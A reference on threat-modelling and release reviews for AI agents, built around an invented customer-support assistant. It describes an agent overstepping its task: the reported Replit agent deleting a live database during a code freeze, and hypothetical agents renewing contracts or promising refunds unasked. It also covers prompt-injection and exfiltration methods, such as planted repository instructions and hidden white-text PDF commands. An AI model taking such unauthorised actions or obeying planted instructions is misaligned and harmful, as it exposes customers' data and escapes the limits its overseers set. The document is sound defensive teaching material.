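# Threat modelling and release decisions for AI agents: attack paths, evidence, residual risk and unapproved external actions

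## What a security review of an AI agent has to decide

A security review of an AI agent examines what the agent could leak, change or send if something goes wrong, and what would stop it. Organisations usually carry one out before releasing an agent and again when it gains new tools or data. The review ends in a recommendation to release the agent, perhaps with conditions, or to hold it back.

An agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can cause actions. A tool is a function that other software makes available to the model, such as a mailbox search, a database query or a payment. To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and the details of the request in an agreed format, and the harness, a layer of ordinary software outside the model, runs the call. The harness then adds the result to the model's context (the text from which the model produces its next output),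 and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer. Many organisations connect tools through a shared interface called the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

The harness also supplies the agent's standing instructions and applies permissions, but this doesn't necessarily keep the agent contained. According to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security leaders, containment depends on the machine or container in which the agent runs and on the controls around it, and a harness may provide neither.

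Reviewers also need the older idea of a trust boundary, a point where data or requests pass between parties that the organisation trusts to different degrees. A stranger's email crosses one when it enters a company's support mailbox, and the reply crosses another when it leaves. Reviewers of conventional software mark these crossings on a diagram and check what the program does at each. The same diagram works for an agent, but material from both sides of a boundary ends up together in the agent's context.

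### Why a valid credential is not enough

A credential, such as a password or an access token, shows a system who or what is making a request, and may also give access to a set of functions. It does not show that a particular use of those functions is part of the agent's task. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices. The agent finds that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor is on the approved list, the amount is within the limit and the credential is valid, but nobody gave the agent the job of entering into contracts. An employee would probably recognise a new commitment and ask someone. Conventional software would stop because renewal falls outside its rules. The agent may pay because it infers that renewal helps with the task.

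An AI agent's model selects each tool call as it works, and small differences in context can change its selection. The code therefore shows which calls are possible, but not which will occur or in what order. In conventional software, developers fix the possible paths in advance, and a reviewer can follow them by reading the code. A careful reviewer of an agent assumes that any combination of calls the permissions allow may occur, and asks what harm it could do.

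Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that the central problem is the harm that can come from a series of actions, each of which the agent was authorised to take. Chu adds that long-term memory lets an attack unfold over time, since text that an agent stores today may influence a session weeks later. The survey covers 116 papers, but one person categorised them all, so its general account of the problem is more dependable than its exact counts.

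### Prompt injection and exfiltration

Prompt injection is text in content the agent reads that makes it follow someone else's instructions. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and a file in the code repository contains an instruction to install an unapproved software package and switch off a security test. The developer didn't write that instruction and may never see it. If the agent acts on it, the injection has worked, but it may do no damage, because repository rules can block the change before it reaches production. Reviewers therefore separate what the agent attempted from the completed effect, which is what changed or left the system.

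Exfiltration is the movement of protected data to a destination not authorised to receive it. The best-known case involving an agent is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. According to Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a guide from a security vendor, one crafted email could cause Copilot to pass internal data to an outsider without the recipient clicking on anything. In EchoLeak, exfiltration resulted from injection, but it can also happen without an attacker, as when an agent attaches the wrong customer's file to an email.

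A language model can't reliably ignore instructions that arrive inside data, because it has no separate channel for commands. With a database, a programmer can send a command separately from the values a user types in, and the database never executes a value. An agent's harness joins the operator's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a fetched web page into one sequence of text, and the model processes all of it together. Labels can mark where the web page begins and ends, and developers train models to give less weight to instructions between those labels. This training makes the model less likely to follow a planted instruction, but doesn't guarantee that it won't. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a submission to the US government from the AI search company Perplexity, argues that agents change core assumptions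 of computer security. For a reviewer, the most important of these is probably the assumption that commands can be kept separate from data.

An agent is useful largely because it acts on what it reads. When a customer emails to ask for another copy of an invoice, the message is data from a stranger and also a legitimate request. A rule to ignore every request in an email would be safe, but it would prevent a support agent from doing its job.

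### Manipulated agents and agents that exceed their task

An agent can also do harm without outside interference. Cycode recounts how a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, describes this kind of failure as work toward an approved objective by an unapproved route. That description also fits the invoice agent and its subscription.

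US agencies now treat the two sources of harm separately. In January 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *NIST CAISI Issues Request for Information on Securing AI Agent Systems*, the request covered both hostile input, such as prompt injection, and harmful behaviour that arises without it. In later guidance, NIST and two security agencies use the term "control incident" only for significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary instructed.

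The distinction matters to a reviewer because the remedies differ. Filters that look for planted instructions may reduce manipulation, but there are none to find when the agent goes too far unprompted. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, which covers a NIST workshop report, makes the related point that a system can be technically secure and still cause harm through its own unintended actions. An independent control, a limit enforced outside the model, helps in both cases because it holds even if the model is mistaken or manipulated. A payment system that blocks new contracts without a manager's approval would have stopped the renewal whatever the reason for it.

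### Whose guidance a reviewer can use

The most widely used list of agent risks is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025 by OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), an open community of security practitioners. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 contributors and a review board with members from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. The entries below follow the launch post by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, and include the incident the post gives for each.

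| Entry | What goes wrong | Incident named |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden instructions redirect the agent | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | Legitimate tools produce destructive results | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Leaked credentials carry an agent beyond its scope | None |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Someone poisons a component that the agent loads while running | GitHub MCP exploit |
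| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Ordinary language leads the agent to run an attacker's code | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Stored text changes behaviour long afterwards | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged messages misdirect groups of agents | None |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | A false signal spreads through automated systems | None |
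| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Polished explanations lead people to approve harmful actions | None |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent conceals its actions or pursues its own course | Replit |

The list covers both sources of harm, with manipulation in its first entry and agents overstepping unprompted in its last. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that none of the risks is theoretical, but their post names an incident for only six of the ten. The list is best read as the considered opinion of a large group of practitioners. It has no legal force and is not a test that an agent can pass or fail, but it gives reviewers a shared vocabulary and helps them notice risks they have missed.

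OWASP also keeps a separate list for language model applications in general. Constantin (2026) reports in *The hardest AI security problems* that the list's 2026 edition moved "excessive agency" from sixth place to third. An agent has excessive agency when it has more functions, permissions or freedom than its task requires, as the invoice agent does.

NIST is a public body whose guidance companies often adopt, but the guidance is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. The January 2026 notice contained questions rather than guidance, and Riggs, Hamin and colleagues summarised the answers in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*. On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents in the training and evaluation of advanced agents. National Law Review's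 *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that these practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, although companies that deploy agents can also apply them.

President Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, and that agencies need not revise older documents. An "SI agent" in a document from October is therefore the same kind of system as an "AI agent" in one from January, and the new name does not imply greater capability.

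Developers are the third source. OpenAI's guide draws on first-hand knowledge of how agents work, and Anthropic (2026) and Perplexity each sent NIST their own account of agent security. These companies know details that outsiders do not, but they also sell agents, so a customer should want independent evidence before relying on a developer's description of its own safeguards. None of these bodies can decide how much risk a particular company should accept with its own customers' data.

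### An invented example: the support assistant

In a hypothetical but plausible case, a company wants to deploy a customer-support assistant that reads incoming email, looks up customer records, fetches web pages and sends replies. The assistant's permitted task is to answer the customer who wrote, using that customer's record and public information, but its tools let it do much more.

| Tool | What the tool allows | What the task needs |
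|---|---|---|
| Read email | Any message to the support address, from anyone | The message that needs an answer |
| Look up a record | Any of 40,000 customer records | The record of the customer who wrote |
| Fetch a web page | Any public web address | Pages that bear on the question |
| Send a reply | Any text to any address | An answer to the customer who wrote |

Nothing in the middle column is a fault in the usual sense. A support service has to accept mail from strangers, and any of the 40,000 customers may write tomorrow. But the company would be giving one agent private data, content written by outsiders and a way to send messages out. The standing instructions can tell the assistant to stay within the right-hand column, but they are text in the model's context, so they make the intended behaviour more likely without enforcing it. Reviewers use the term blast radius for the harm that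 is still possible with the enforced controls in place. Until the company enforces narrower limits, the assistant's blast radius includes every customer record.

### What the review produces, and who uses it

The engineers who build the assistant mostly need the attack paths. An attack path is a feasible series of steps from something an attacker can influence to a harmful effect. If it is described well, engineers can see where a control would stop the attack. The staff who monitor the assistant after release use the same paths to decide what to log and what should raise an alarm. The review should include a similar record for harm that starts without an attacker, beginning with the task and how the agent might overreach.

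Each attack path comes with evidence, which lets an engineer reproduce the problem and later check the repair. Reviewers grade the evidence by how directly it shows that the path works, from a hypothesis on a diagram to an observed, completed effect. They separately state how confident they are in the finding, which is different from how likely or severe the harm would be. For example, a reviewer may believe that a leak would expose every customer but have only a design document as evidence. Whoever decides on the release needs to know both severity and confidence, because a severe finding calls for a repair if it is certain but may call for another week of tests if it is not.

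Some risk will remain after the repairs. This residual risk goes to a risk owner, a named person with the authority to accept it and answer for it. In the example, the engineer who wants to release the agent on Friday would be a poor choice. The head of customer service might be suitable, if the company has authorised them to accept a risk to 40,000 people's data.

Reviewers recommend whether to release the agent, but the decision belongs to the people who control the release gate, a point that a system may not pass until stated conditions are met. The October practices similarly call for a structured risk assessment before a training run, evaluation or deployment, and for work to start only when leadership is satisfied with the assessment, according to National Law Review. The reviewers' recommendation should also name the changes that would call for a new review, since OpenAI points out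 that a connector that can only read data today may gain the ability to write after an update.

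## Tracing attack paths from untrusted input to outside effect

Reviewers find attack paths by starting with the input an outsider can give the agent and working out what the agent could then do. OpenAI recommends tracing each route from untrusted context to the action it leads to, then identifying the independent control that limits the effect. Reviewers list the parts of the system, draw how data and authority move between them, and mark the trust boundaries. They then pair every untrusted input with every harmful effect and look for a control on each route.

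### Listing what the agent can read, use and reach

The inventory covers the agent's inputs, the data it can read, its tools, the credentials those tools use and the destinations they can reach. The invented support assistant's obvious inputs are emails and web pages, but customer records may be another. If staff paste customers' messages into a notes field, the company's own database contains text written by outsiders, and the assistant will read it whenever it opens the record. *Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026), a practitioner's guide, also counts tool descriptions as inputs, because the model reads them when it chooses a tool and another company may have written them.

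The assistant's reply tool can send email to any address. Its web tool can also send data out, although most people would think of it only as an input. To fetch a page, the harness sends the page's address to a server, whose operator can read it. Any customer data in the address has then left the company. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that a tool can pass data out in the same way by loading an image or offering the user a link to click.

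The lookup tool connects to the database through a service account (a login for software rather than a person) that can read all 40,000 records. OpenAI advises companies to record an owner and an expected effect for each capability. Reviewers then know whom to ask about a tool.

### Drawing the flow of data and authority

The usual drawing is a data flow diagram, which shows processes, data stores, the flows between them and the outside parties at either end. *Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, describes how Microsoft's engineers add trust boundaries to the diagram and are suspicious of any store that nobody seems to read. In the paper's worked example, the diagram showed sales data going into a database but nobody reading it, because the customer had never mentioned who would. The support assistant's conversation log is probably a store like this. It will fill up with customers'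 details, and support staff may read it, as may an outside company that hosts it.

A second line on the drawing, the authority path, shows on whose behalf each action happens and which credential permits it. A customer who writes to the support address is entitled to see only one record. The assistant calls the lookup tool for that customer, but the tool connects with the service account, which can access every record in the database. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone with narrow permissions gets a program with broad ones to act for them. *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, a ten-phase procedure for reviewing agents, treats it as a trust boundary problem because the agent crosses a boundary that the user could not.

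AI Village's *Meta AI Agent Account Takeover* illustrates the flaw with a simplified support agent that has privileged tools, such as one for changing the email address on an account. Nothing checks that the person asking owns the account, and AI Village attributes the vulnerability to that missing check, not to the language model. OpenAI's remedy gives each task its own token, which the harness exchanges for a short-lived credential limited to one resource and one action. That credential would give the support agent access only to the record of the customer who wrote in, regardless of the model's output.

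Besides the emails and replies, reviewers mark the database lookup, the web requests and the pages they bring back as crossings on the drawing. At each crossing they ask who is making the request, whether that party is allowed to make it, and whether anything logs it. The hardest question is which side of the boundary the model belongs on. Hernan and colleagues redrew the salespeople's computers in their example as outside parties, because an attacker who controls a computer can make it send anything. Reviewers can treat the model the same way, because once its context contains a stranger's text, any tool call it makes could be the stranger's request.

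### Three paths through the support assistant

If the notes field is untrusted, the assistant has three untrusted inputs: emails, web pages and notes. The three effects that matter most are a reply containing someone else's data, a web request containing it, and a commitment that the company hasn't approved. That makes nine pairs of input and effect, few enough to check by hand. For each pair, the reviewers ask what would stop the effect if the model did exactly what an attacker wanted. The standing instructions don't count, because they aren't an independent control. Having a second model review the tool calls isn't enough either. OpenAI classes such a review as advisory and advises against relying on it alone where an effect must not happen automatically.

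In Path 1, an attacker sends the support address an email that makes the assistant look up another customer's record and put it in the reply. Every component works as designed. The mailbox accepts mail from anyone, the database accepts the service account, and the reply tool sends whatever text it receives. A lookup tool that opens only the sender's own record would stop both strangers and customers from using this path. Sending replies only to addresses on file would stop strangers, but the attacker may be a customer.

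In path 2 the same data leaves in a web request. The reply may be ordinary, so a staff member who approves every reply would see nothing wrong. OpenAI says of a similar agent that drafts messages that approval can limit what the agent sends, but doesn't undo its reading of sensitive data or stop data leaving by another route.

Restricting the lookup protects less against path 2 than against path 1. Suppose an honest customer asks a question and the assistant fetches a web page that contains planted instructions. The customer's own record is legitimately in the context, and the instructions can still cause the assistant to send it out in the next web request. The restriction cuts the exposure from 40,000 records to one per conversation, but to close the path, the company also has to control which web addresses the assistant can request.

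Path 3 has no attacker. A customer complains about a late delivery, and the assistant promises a refund without the required approval. Pairing inputs with effects can easily miss this path because no input contains an instruction to make the promise. Starting from the task is more likely to reveal it, since a refund might seem a helpful way to handle the complaint, as renewing the subscription did in the invoice agent's case. The assistant has no payment tool, so no money moves, but the customer has the promise in writing and may hold the company to it.

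A control for path 3 is harder to build because a promise is ordinary text. A filter could search outgoing replies for mentions of refunds, but the assistant can word a promise in many ways. The company could have a person approve every reply in a conversation about money, but it would still need a way to identify those conversations.

### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", has a quick test for leaks such as paths 1 and 2. It checks whether an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". An attacker can trick an agent that has all three, as the support assistant does, into fetching the data and sending it out.

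Willison names 17 products and features, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2025, in which this type of attack worked. His list shows that capable companies keep shipping the combination, but it can't be used to estimate how often attacks succeed because it includes only successful ones. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave, which left the model as susceptible as before. No vendor can block that route for a customer who connects one company's mailbox tool to another company's web tool.

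Willison is also deeply suspicious of products that claim to detect and block these attacks. Vendors tend to advertise that their products catch 95 per cent of them, which he regards as a failing grade in web security because an attacker can try again. He advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid putting all the ingredients for an attack in one agent.

The trifecta tests only for data theft. An agent that cannot send data out passes the test even if it deletes every customer record on a stranger's instruction.

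### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers that case as well. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

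Changing state means altering something that lasts, such as a record or a setting. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the addition of state changes because it covers the harmful actions that his own test leaves out.

Meta's example is an email assistant, which could comply by giving up any one property. It could give up A by reading mail only from trusted senders, B by working somewhere with no sensitive data, such as a test environment, or C by sending messages only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft. These options fit a personal mailbox better than a support desk, which has to accept mail from strangers and needs customer records to answer it. The company also can't treat its customers as trusted recipients when one of them may be the attacker, as in path 1.

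Meta says an agent should not operate autonomously if it needs all three properties and can't start a new session with a fresh context. At a minimum, it needs supervision through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

Meta also allows an agent to change its properties partway through a session, for example by using the internet first and then losing outside communication when it gains access to internal systems. The support assistant could similarly fetch any web pages first, and the harness would switch the web tool off when the assistant opened the customer's record. This would close path 2, as long as the assistant kept no customer data from earlier conversations. Path 1 would stay open, because the assistant still has to send a reply.

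Willison later objected that Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", although an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do damage without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes any sensitive system. An agent without B can therefore change only things that don't matter to its user's security, for instance inside a sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule consistent, but it means reviewers have to decide which systems are sensitive before they can apply it.

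The rule also leaves unclear whether changing state includes changes to the agent's own internal state, such as its memory. This question was raised in a commentary published the day after Meta's post and also titled *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). It matters because the rule applies to one session at a time. If memory doesn't count, a compliant session could store a planted instruction, and a later session with access to private data and a way to send data out could act on it.

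Meta concedes that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it. It adds that the rule isn't sufficient protection against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, so path 3 is outside the rule's scope. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, the principle that each part of a system should have only the access it needs. The rule is most useful early in a review, because an agent whose design breaks it needs supervision or a different design. Reviewers still need to trace the attack paths when a design complies.

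### Reviewing tools in combination

The two tools in path 2 share one context, so the model can copy text from a customer record into the address of a web page. A reviewer who looked at each tool separately would probably approve both, because the lookup tool can't send anything outside the company and the web tool can't open a customer record.

The security writer Bruce Schneier describes an attack of this kind in *Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft*. Notion, a workspace application, had just released agents that could read a company's files and search the web. The attack hid instructions in a PDF, in white text on a white background. The agent would collect confidential client data from the files and send it out in a web search query. Notion presumably added search so that agents could look up information, but every query also sends text outside the company.

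Sometimes a single connector provides every step of an attack path. Willison points to GitHub's official MCP server, which could read issues that anyone may file on a public project, read private code, and publish proposed changes. A reviewer who listed it as a single tool called "GitHub" would miss the leak. Reviewers therefore need to list each connector's functions separately before they look at combinations.

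The problem is older than AI agents. Hernan and colleagues acknowledge that securing each component doesn't prove the whole system secure, and that threats often appear only when engineers join systems. Joining them often breaks an assumption that one system relied on, such as that it would never be connected to the internet. OpenAI wants tests of combinations to be a standard part of security testing. It also gives the example of an agent with a command line and unrestricted network access, which can get around the controls on its other tools.

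Checking every combination by hand soon becomes impractical. Four tools make six pairs, but 20 tools make 190, and some leaks need three tools or more. It's quicker to label each function with the Rule of Two properties it provides and look for sessions whose labels cover all three. Schneider recommends a similar check, based on the trifecta, for every type of session the agent runs. The company can repeat the check whenever someone adds a tool.

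### Attack trees

Labels can show that a leak is possible, but not which repair would stop it. To work that out, reviewers can draw an attack tree. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) describes the method for computer systems in general. The attacker's goal goes at the top, with the ways of achieving it underneath. An OR node needs only one of its branches to succeed, while an AND node needs them all. In Schneier's example, a thief can open a safe by picking the lock, learning the combination or cutting through the safe, so these are OR branches. To overhear the combination, the thief must get the owner to say it and be listening at the time, so these are AND branches.

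A tree for paths 1 and 2 might look like this:

- **Goal: an outsider obtains another customer's record (AND)**
  - The outsider's instruction reaches the assistant (OR)
    - in an email
    - in a web page
    - in the notes field of a record
  - The model follows the instruction
  - The lookup tool can open the other customer's record
  - The record leaves the company (OR)
    - in a reply
    - in a web request

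The reviewers mark each of the lowest entries as possible or impossible and work upwards. An OR node is possible if any branch is, and an AND node only if every branch is. They should mark "the model follows the instruction" as possible, since nobody can guarantee otherwise. The goal is then achievable unless the company blocks another branch of the AND node at the top. If the lookup tool can't open the other customer's record, the attack fails however the instruction came in. Blocking only web requests helps much less, because the record can still leave in a reply.

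Reviewers can label nodes with costs instead of "possible" and "impossible". An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches. In Schneier's example, the cheapest way into the safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person more, so that the bribe would cost $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because the thief can use threats instead. Similarly, closing one of an agent's exits may add little protection if an attacker can use another. For agents, "possible" and "impossible" are probably the safer labels, because the cost of attacking a language model can change quickly and few reviewers would know it.

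Attack trees are useful only if they start from a goal that somebody might have. Schneider writes each goal as a story with a person, an aim and a result. For the support assistant, a customer might want a competitor's order history so they can undercut its prices. He thinks a story that fits no person is usually a worry rather than a threat. Schneier accepts that whoever draws the tree may forget an attack, and suggests having someone else extend the tree.

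### What STRIDE and MAESTRO add

Checklists can also help people notice attacks they would otherwise forget. The best known is STRIDE, whose six letters stand for six types of threat. Kohnfelder and Garg proposed it for all of Microsoft's products in *The threats to our products* (1999). The definitions below follow Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework*, and the questions apply them to the support assistant.

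| Threat | Meaning | Question for the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | Can a stranger write in a customer's name? |
| Tampering | Changing data without authorisation | Can an outsider alter the notes in a record? |
| Repudiation | Denying responsibility for an action | Can the company tell which email led to a lookup? |
| Information disclosure | Seeing data without permission | Can one customer receive another's record? |
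| Denial of service | Overwhelming the system | Can one email start an endless series of lookups? |
| Elevation of privilege | Having permissions one shouldn't | Can a stranger make use of the service account? |

Hernan and colleagues check the data flow diagram for these threats one element at a time. They check processes for all six; data flows and stores for tampering, disclosure and denial of service; and outside parties for spoofing and repudiation. This is laborious, but it raises questions that tracing a particular attack may not.

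The spoofing question, for example, reveals a weakness in the repair for path 1. If the harness identifies customers by the address their email came from, an attacker who forges that address can have the lookup tool open the victim's record. In 1999, Kohnfelder and Garg listed forged email as an example of spoofing. Sending replies only to the address on file is worth doing after all, because the answer would go to the real customer, not the attacker. It would not stop the forged email from setting off path 2.

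Schneider objects that STRIDE can miss attacks with several steps. He imagines a review of an office assistant in which the mailbox, document search, model and tools each pass, but an attack like EchoLeak would still work. This is a fair criticism of reviewing components separately, but less so of STRIDE's six categories. Kohnfelder and Garg's memo already described attacks in which one minor break-in leads to another, and Schneider says that reviewers can find the problem by applying STRIDE to the whole path. STRIDE fits path 3 poorly, though, because the assistant has permission to send the email and nobody has deceived it.

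MAESTRO is a threat-modelling framework designed for AI agents by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It divides a system into seven layers: the model, its data, the agent software, the infrastructure, monitoring, security and compliance, and the surrounding users, outside services and other agents. Reviewers look for threats in each layer and then for attacks that cross several. *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* includes a cross-layer pattern in which human reviewers have too much to check and are working with an agent they have come to trust. This pattern is especially relevant to a company that relies on staff to approve the assistant's replies.

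Working through all ten phases may be more than the review needs for an agent with four tools. Schneider uses MAESTRO at the end to check whether he has overlooked a layer, which seems sensible. For the support assistant, this check might prompt someone to ask whether the logs would show what data the assistant had sent out in a web request.

The evidence for all of these methods comes more from practitioners' experience than from measurement. Hernan and colleagues say there is no well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model, and they distrust anyone who claims to have the only right approach. It makes sense to trace paths first, since they lead directly to controls, and then use at least one checklist to look for gaps.

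### Writing down a path

Engineers need a record of the attack path that is specific enough to test, because they can't repair a finding labelled only "prompt injection". The record has eight fields, which are filled in here for path 1 in the unrepaired support assistant.

| Field | Path 1 |
|---|---|
| Entry point | An email to the support address, from anyone |
| Preconditions | The sender knows a detail that identifies another customer; the lookup tool accepts it; nobody checks the reply before it leaves |
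| Steps | The harness adds the email to the context; the model requests the other customer's record; the database returns it; the model writes it into a reply; the reply tool sends it |
| Data | One customer's record per lookup, from a database of 40,000 |
| Exit channel | The email reply |
| Controls crossed | The standing instructions, which are advisory; the database login, which the service account passes; no independent control |
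| Completed effect | Someone outside the company holds another customer's record, and the company can't recall it |
| Owner | The head of customer service, with the engineering lead responsible for the repair |

The preconditions need the most care because each one can be checked. The attack is harder if the lookup tool accepts only full account numbers, but if the tool accepts a surname or returns several records at once, the attack is easier and the data field is wrong. The controls field should include controls that failed to stop the attack, so that nobody later counts the database login as protection.

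Until a test shows the record leaving, the completed effect is a prediction, so the reviewers give the path a low evidence grade. They score its severity separately. The owner field matches OpenAI's advice that a threat model should identify accountable owners for consequential effects.

After a repair, the reviewers update the path's record and try the path again. Once the lookup tool opens only the sender's record, a request for someone else's record should fail at the database, and the log should show the refusal. Forging the sender's address then becomes a precondition of the attack. Path 2 needs its own record because, although it shares an entry point with path 1, its exit channel is the web request, and whoever runs the company's network may be responsible for the repair.

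## What counts as evidence that an attack path works

Path 1 has a low evidence grade because nobody has tried the attack. The lookup tool may have a check that the reviewers missed, or the model may not make the request.

### Five grades of evidence

The scale below is an arrangement made for this reference, not a published standard.

| Grade | What the reviewers have | What they still don't know |
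|---|---|---|
| 1. Hypothesis | A path that makes sense on the diagram | Whether the system allows each step |
| 2. Supported by code or configuration | Code, settings or permissions that allow each step | Whether the model would take those steps |
| 3. Attempted by the model | A test in which the model requested the harmful action | Whether the action would take effect |
| 4. Completed in a matching test | A test of the release configuration in which the harm occurred | How often it would happen |
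| 5. Observed in real use | Harm to real data, people or systems | Often, exactly how it happened |

The grade applies to the whole path. Suppose one test shows the model requesting another customer's record, and a separate test shows the reply tool sending a harmless message to a stranger. These results make Path 1 more believable, but in neither test did a record travel from the database to an outsider. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly classes a path as a constructed scenario until one observation covers all of it, even if every step has worked in a laboratory.

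That paper's scale has four levels. Level A is a controlled demonstration of a weakness that researchers built themselves, level B is risky behaviour in an unmodified product, level C is confirmed harm outside the laboratory, and level D is a hypothesis. Levels D and C roughly match grades 1 and 5. The scale helps when comparing claims about many systems, but for a company reviewing its own assistant, the difference between an attempt and a completed effect is more useful.

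*ATOBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that look for security flaws, has them label each claim verified, suspected or rejected. "Rejected" means that the agent tested the claim and could not support it. The five grades have no equivalent, so reviewers should record tests that did not support the claim beside the grade. They should keep these separate from tests that did not run properly. If the test mailbox was offline, for example, the lack of a record there doesn't show whether the attack worked. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026), which reran published demonstrations of AI-driven vulnerability testing, has a separate verdict for incomplete evidence.

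Higher-grade evidence isn't better for every question. According to *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), an assessment is valid only if its method can produce the kind of evidence required to answer the question. Reviewers can't establish how a model will respond to a hostile email by reading code. But if they want to know whether a repaired lookup tool could ever open the wrong record, they will probably learn more from reading its code than from a series of failed attacks.

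Reviewers also have to establish that the effect was unauthorised. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) points out that behaviour can look dangerous and be reproducible without being a vulnerability. An accountant who acts for two customers may be entitled to see both records, so a test of path 1 needs a sender who is clearly not entitled to see both.

### AgentXploit: from candidate path to working attack

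Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured how hard it is to get from source code to a confirmed attack in *AgentXploit*. Their automated system does "white-box" audits of agents before release, meaning that it can read an agent's code, configuration and documentation and attack a running copy. Outside attackers usually have less access, so an attack counts only if it goes through a route open to them, such as an uploaded file, and doesn't directly read or change protected parts of the target.

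An AI agent called the Analyzer searches the code for ways outside input could reach a sensitive operation, such as running a command. It records each one as a candidate path, with the entry point, preconditions and supporting code. A second agent, the Exploiter, turns candidates into attacks and revises the ones that fail. A separate program, the verifier, decides whether an attack succeeded by checking whether the harm occurred, for example by inspecting a database or looking for an outbound request. Liang and colleagues treat a candidate as a hypothesis until the verifier confirms an attack, even when the code supports every step.

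The AgentXploit evaluation covered 72 vulnerabilities in 12 open-source agent projects, each confirmed beforehand by running a known attack. Over three runs, the Analyzer found an average of 71.8 per cent of the attack paths from the code alone. The Exploiter produced a working attack for 88.0 per cent of the vulnerabilities when it was given a description of them. When the system had to both find a path and exploit it, it succeeded on 59.3 per cent. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, succeeded on 38.4 per cent with the same underlying model, or 46.3 per cent when its limit on text processed was raised to match AgentXploit's.

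All of these vulnerabilities were real, so each failure was a false negative. The Analyzer missed more than a quarter of the paths even with access to the source code, and the Exploiter failed on about one in eight of the vulnerabilities it was given. Reviewers therefore can't treat a path as closed just because a code search missed it or an attack failed. A second experiment used AgentDojo, a public benchmark that specifies where the attacker should place an injection. The Exploiter's success rate there rose from 48.0 per cent to 79.2 per cent after 50 rounds of revision.

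The Analyzer also reported paths that didn't exist. Liang and colleagues checked all five of its candidates for one project and found that two were valid, one was a real problem outside the benchmark's scope, and two were false positives. Five candidates are too few to estimate an error rate, but the false positives illustrate why support in the code is only grade 2.

The percentages may not apply to other agents. One project supplied 22 of the 72 vulnerabilities, and without it the success rate in the first run was 48.0 per cent. Only 13 attacks began in material that the agent retrieved, such as a document. An attack on the support assistant through a web page would also begin this way. The main experiments used one model family, whose training data may have included some of the published vulnerabilities. The comparison with Codex doesn't show why AgentXploit did better, because the two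 systems also differed in their prompts and in when they stopped. The separation of roles is still worth copying, because whoever writes an attack shouldn't decide whether it worked.

### What a reproducible finding must preserve

An engineer who receives a finding needs to be able to run the test again, before and after the repair. The evidence file should contain:

- **Model and harness versions**, with the standing instructions and settings. A provider can change a hosted model, so the date matters too.
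- **Permissions**, including which credential each tool used and what it allowed.
- **The input**, meaning the exact email and a saved copy of any web page, since the live page may change.
- **The full trace**, with the model's context, its outputs, and every tool call and result in order.
- **The control's decision**, with the rule that allowed or refused the action, or a note that no control existed.
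- **A receipt at the destination**, meaning the message or web request as it arrived, with the time.

The evidence comes from different systems, so someone has to be able to match it up later. *ProtoArena* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can exploit flaws in how software components communicate, gives each run a case identifier that links the trace, measurements and service logs to the verdict.

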